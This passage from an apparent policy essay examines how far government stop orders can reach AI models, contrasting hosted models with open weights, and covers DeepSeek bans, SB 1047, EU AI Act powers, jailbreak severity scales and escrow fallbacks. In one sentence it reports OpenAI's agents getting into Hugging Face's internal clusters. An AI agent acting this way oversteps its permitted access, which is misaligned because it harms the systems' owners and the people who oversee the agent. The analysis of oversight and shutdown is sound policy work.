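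### What a stop order cannot reach

The June order worked quickly because Anthropic was one identifiable company and could refuse requests for the models. An authority has less control over a model when other people have copies of it.

| How the insurer uses a model | Who can be ordered to stop | What happens to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by its developer | The developer | It fails at once |
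| Open weights on a rented cloud service | The cloud company | It fails until the insurer moves the weights |
| Open weights on the insurer's machines | The insurer | It works until the insurer complies |
| A renamed variant on the insurer's machines | The insurer, if anyone recognises the model | It may work indefinitely |

The Chinese company DeepSeek offers its R1 model as a hosted service and publishes the weights. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for about two months, and Australia banned it from government devices. The weights stayed on Hugging Face throughout, and Microsoft began offering R1 from its cloud in the same week as the Italian order.

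Stopping DeepSeek's service was enough to address regulators' main worry, which was personal data going to China, because a copy of the model on the insurer's own machines sends DeepSeek nothing. These bans would have achieved very little against a backdoor in the weights.

Removing a model from a registry stops new downloads there but doesn't delete existing copies. One of the malicious GGUF models found in November 2026 reportedly remained on a mirror after Hugging Face had taken it down. A registry could block a file by its digest, but anyone could evade the block by changing a single weight. Derivatives are even harder to remove because publishers often do not name the parent model. If a court ordered Hugging Face to remove Qwen and everything made from it, the site would have to find more than 150,000 models. Comparing weights would identify many of them, but someone would first have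 to decide to run the comparison.

California's legislature addressed this problem in SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest AI models. Before training a model, developers would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The final text limited the shutdown to training and to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so no one would have had to switch off copies on other people's machines. No developer who published weights could have met a broader duty. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

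SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down customers' models. Such a rule could apply to some open-weight models. The full version of R1 has 671 billion weights at about one byte each, so running it takes nearly 700 gigabytes of fast memory. Most people would have to rent that from a company that a government can identify. Smaller models made from R1's output can run on a laptop, with no outside company to shut them down.

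The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to providers, who cannot recall weights they no longer control. According to the preamble, the Act's obligations may be harder to enforce after an open-source release.

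US export rules have a similar gap, because they generally do not cover technology that anyone can freely obtain. A company may therefore need a licence to rent out a model but not to publish the weights of an equally capable one.

### Who escapes the stop

Making a component easier to stop also increases the harm a mistaken order can do. If every insurer used one hosted model, a government could correct a dangerous fault for all of them within hours, but a mistaken order would stop them all just as quickly. Spreading the insurers over many downloaded models would remove that risk, along with most of the government's ability to act.

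The risk of a stop also affects which components people choose. An honest company will probably use the approved model because it has contracts and a reputation to protect, but someone planning an attack has every reason to use weights that no supplier can switch off. Foreign governments may also want such weights, for legitimate reasons. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the June order undermined the strategy behind America's AI export programme (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* predicts that other countries will develop their own models. These are predictions, and nobody seems to have measured how many customers left American suppliers after the order.

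A rough calculation shows when a stop is still worthwhile. Suppose that suspending a model costs honest users $10 million a day, and that if officials are right about a flaw, attackers will do $1 billion of damage a day. (Both figures are invented.) If half of that damage depends on the suspended model, the suspension pays for itself when the chance that officials are right is above

10 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000) = 2%.

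If attackers could do 95% of the damage with other models, the chance must be above 10 ÷ (0.05 × 1,000) = 20%. The argument over Fable 5 was largely about the remaining share, the damage attackers could do only with that model. Anthropic's tests were meant to show that this share was close to zero. A government that wants to suspend one model should at least check what the others can do.

### The case for interruption

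There are still good reasons to want this power, because a process that takes a month is too slow for some incidents. When attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, PyPI blocked downloads within about two and a half hours, and few people would have wanted it to hold a hearing first. OpenAI's agents got into several of Hugging Face's internal clusters over a weekend.

The provider of a hosted model can also repair it for every user, which isn't possible with open weights. Anthropic could put its new classifier in front of every user of Fable 5, whether or not they wanted it. With downloaded weights, each user decides whether to install such a filter, and an attacker will leave it out.

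Even Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it objects to how this block was carried out and asks for a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. The government has kept wide discretion. When Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, he reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Officials can also restrict a model without a formal order. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* cites a report that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

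PyPI's handling of LiteLLM suggests that a good stop order has a public reason and ends once the problem is fixed. PyPI blocked every version at first, but its reason was public, and it lifted the block after the two malicious releases were removed, so users could install version 1.82.6 again. The June order included no technical reasons and applied "until further notice". It could also have restricted only cybersecurity requests, as the new classifier eventually did, although Anthropic needed time to build it.

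### Notice and a chance to respond

Hearing from the supplier first can prevent mistakes as well as unfairness. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Department of War's risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of how Anthropic's technology worked, which the company could easily have corrected. The appeals court in Washington rejected the company's due-process argument, so U.S. law on this point is unsettled.

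Advance notice can also help attackers. If the government had announced a week ahead that it would suspend Fable 5 over a jailbreak, attackers would have had a week to look for the jailbreak and use it. EU law normally gives a provider at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but it lets the Commission act sooner in urgent cases. The Fable 5 suspension lasted only slightly longer than ten working days.

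An urgent order could take effect at once and expire after, say, 14 days unless the authority published its reasons and an independent body agreed. The authority could show secret evidence to that body alone. Honest users would still lose the model for up to 14 days, but they would know the date by which the authority had to justify its decision.

It would also help to agree in advance on what is serious enough to justify a stop. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would score low on the first criterion. The criteria are sensible, but the companies writing them would benefit from a lenient scale, so a public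 body should set the thresholds.

### Fallbacks and escrow

The insurer can't influence any of this, so it needs a replacement ready. A second American hosted model would protect it from a fault at one supplier, but is subject to the same government. The downloaded Qwen model would keep working if the US government suspended every hosted model, though a regulator that distrusted Chinese models could forbid the insurer to use it. An American hosted model and Qwen together are safer than two models of either kind, because the same order is unlikely to stop both.

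Greenberg Traurig warns that switching models can require its own review, since a company may have promised customers that their data will go only to certain suppliers. The insurer could complete that review now and send one question in 20 to the replacement model. Doing so would also show the engineers how much worse the replacement's answers are.

Some companies use escrow for ordinary software. The supplier deposits its source code with a third party, who releases it to customers if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. A supplier could deposit a model's weights in the same way. This would protect the insurer against a commercial failure, provided the insurer could afford the machines to run the model. But suppliers have reason to refuse, because each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

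Escrow would not have kept Fable 5 running. The June letter also required a licence for transfers to foreign nationals inside the United States, so the escrow agent would have needed permission to give the weights to a foreign customer. Customers could have avoided this only by already holding the weights when the order arrived, and the government would then have found it much harder to stop the model if its fears had been justified.
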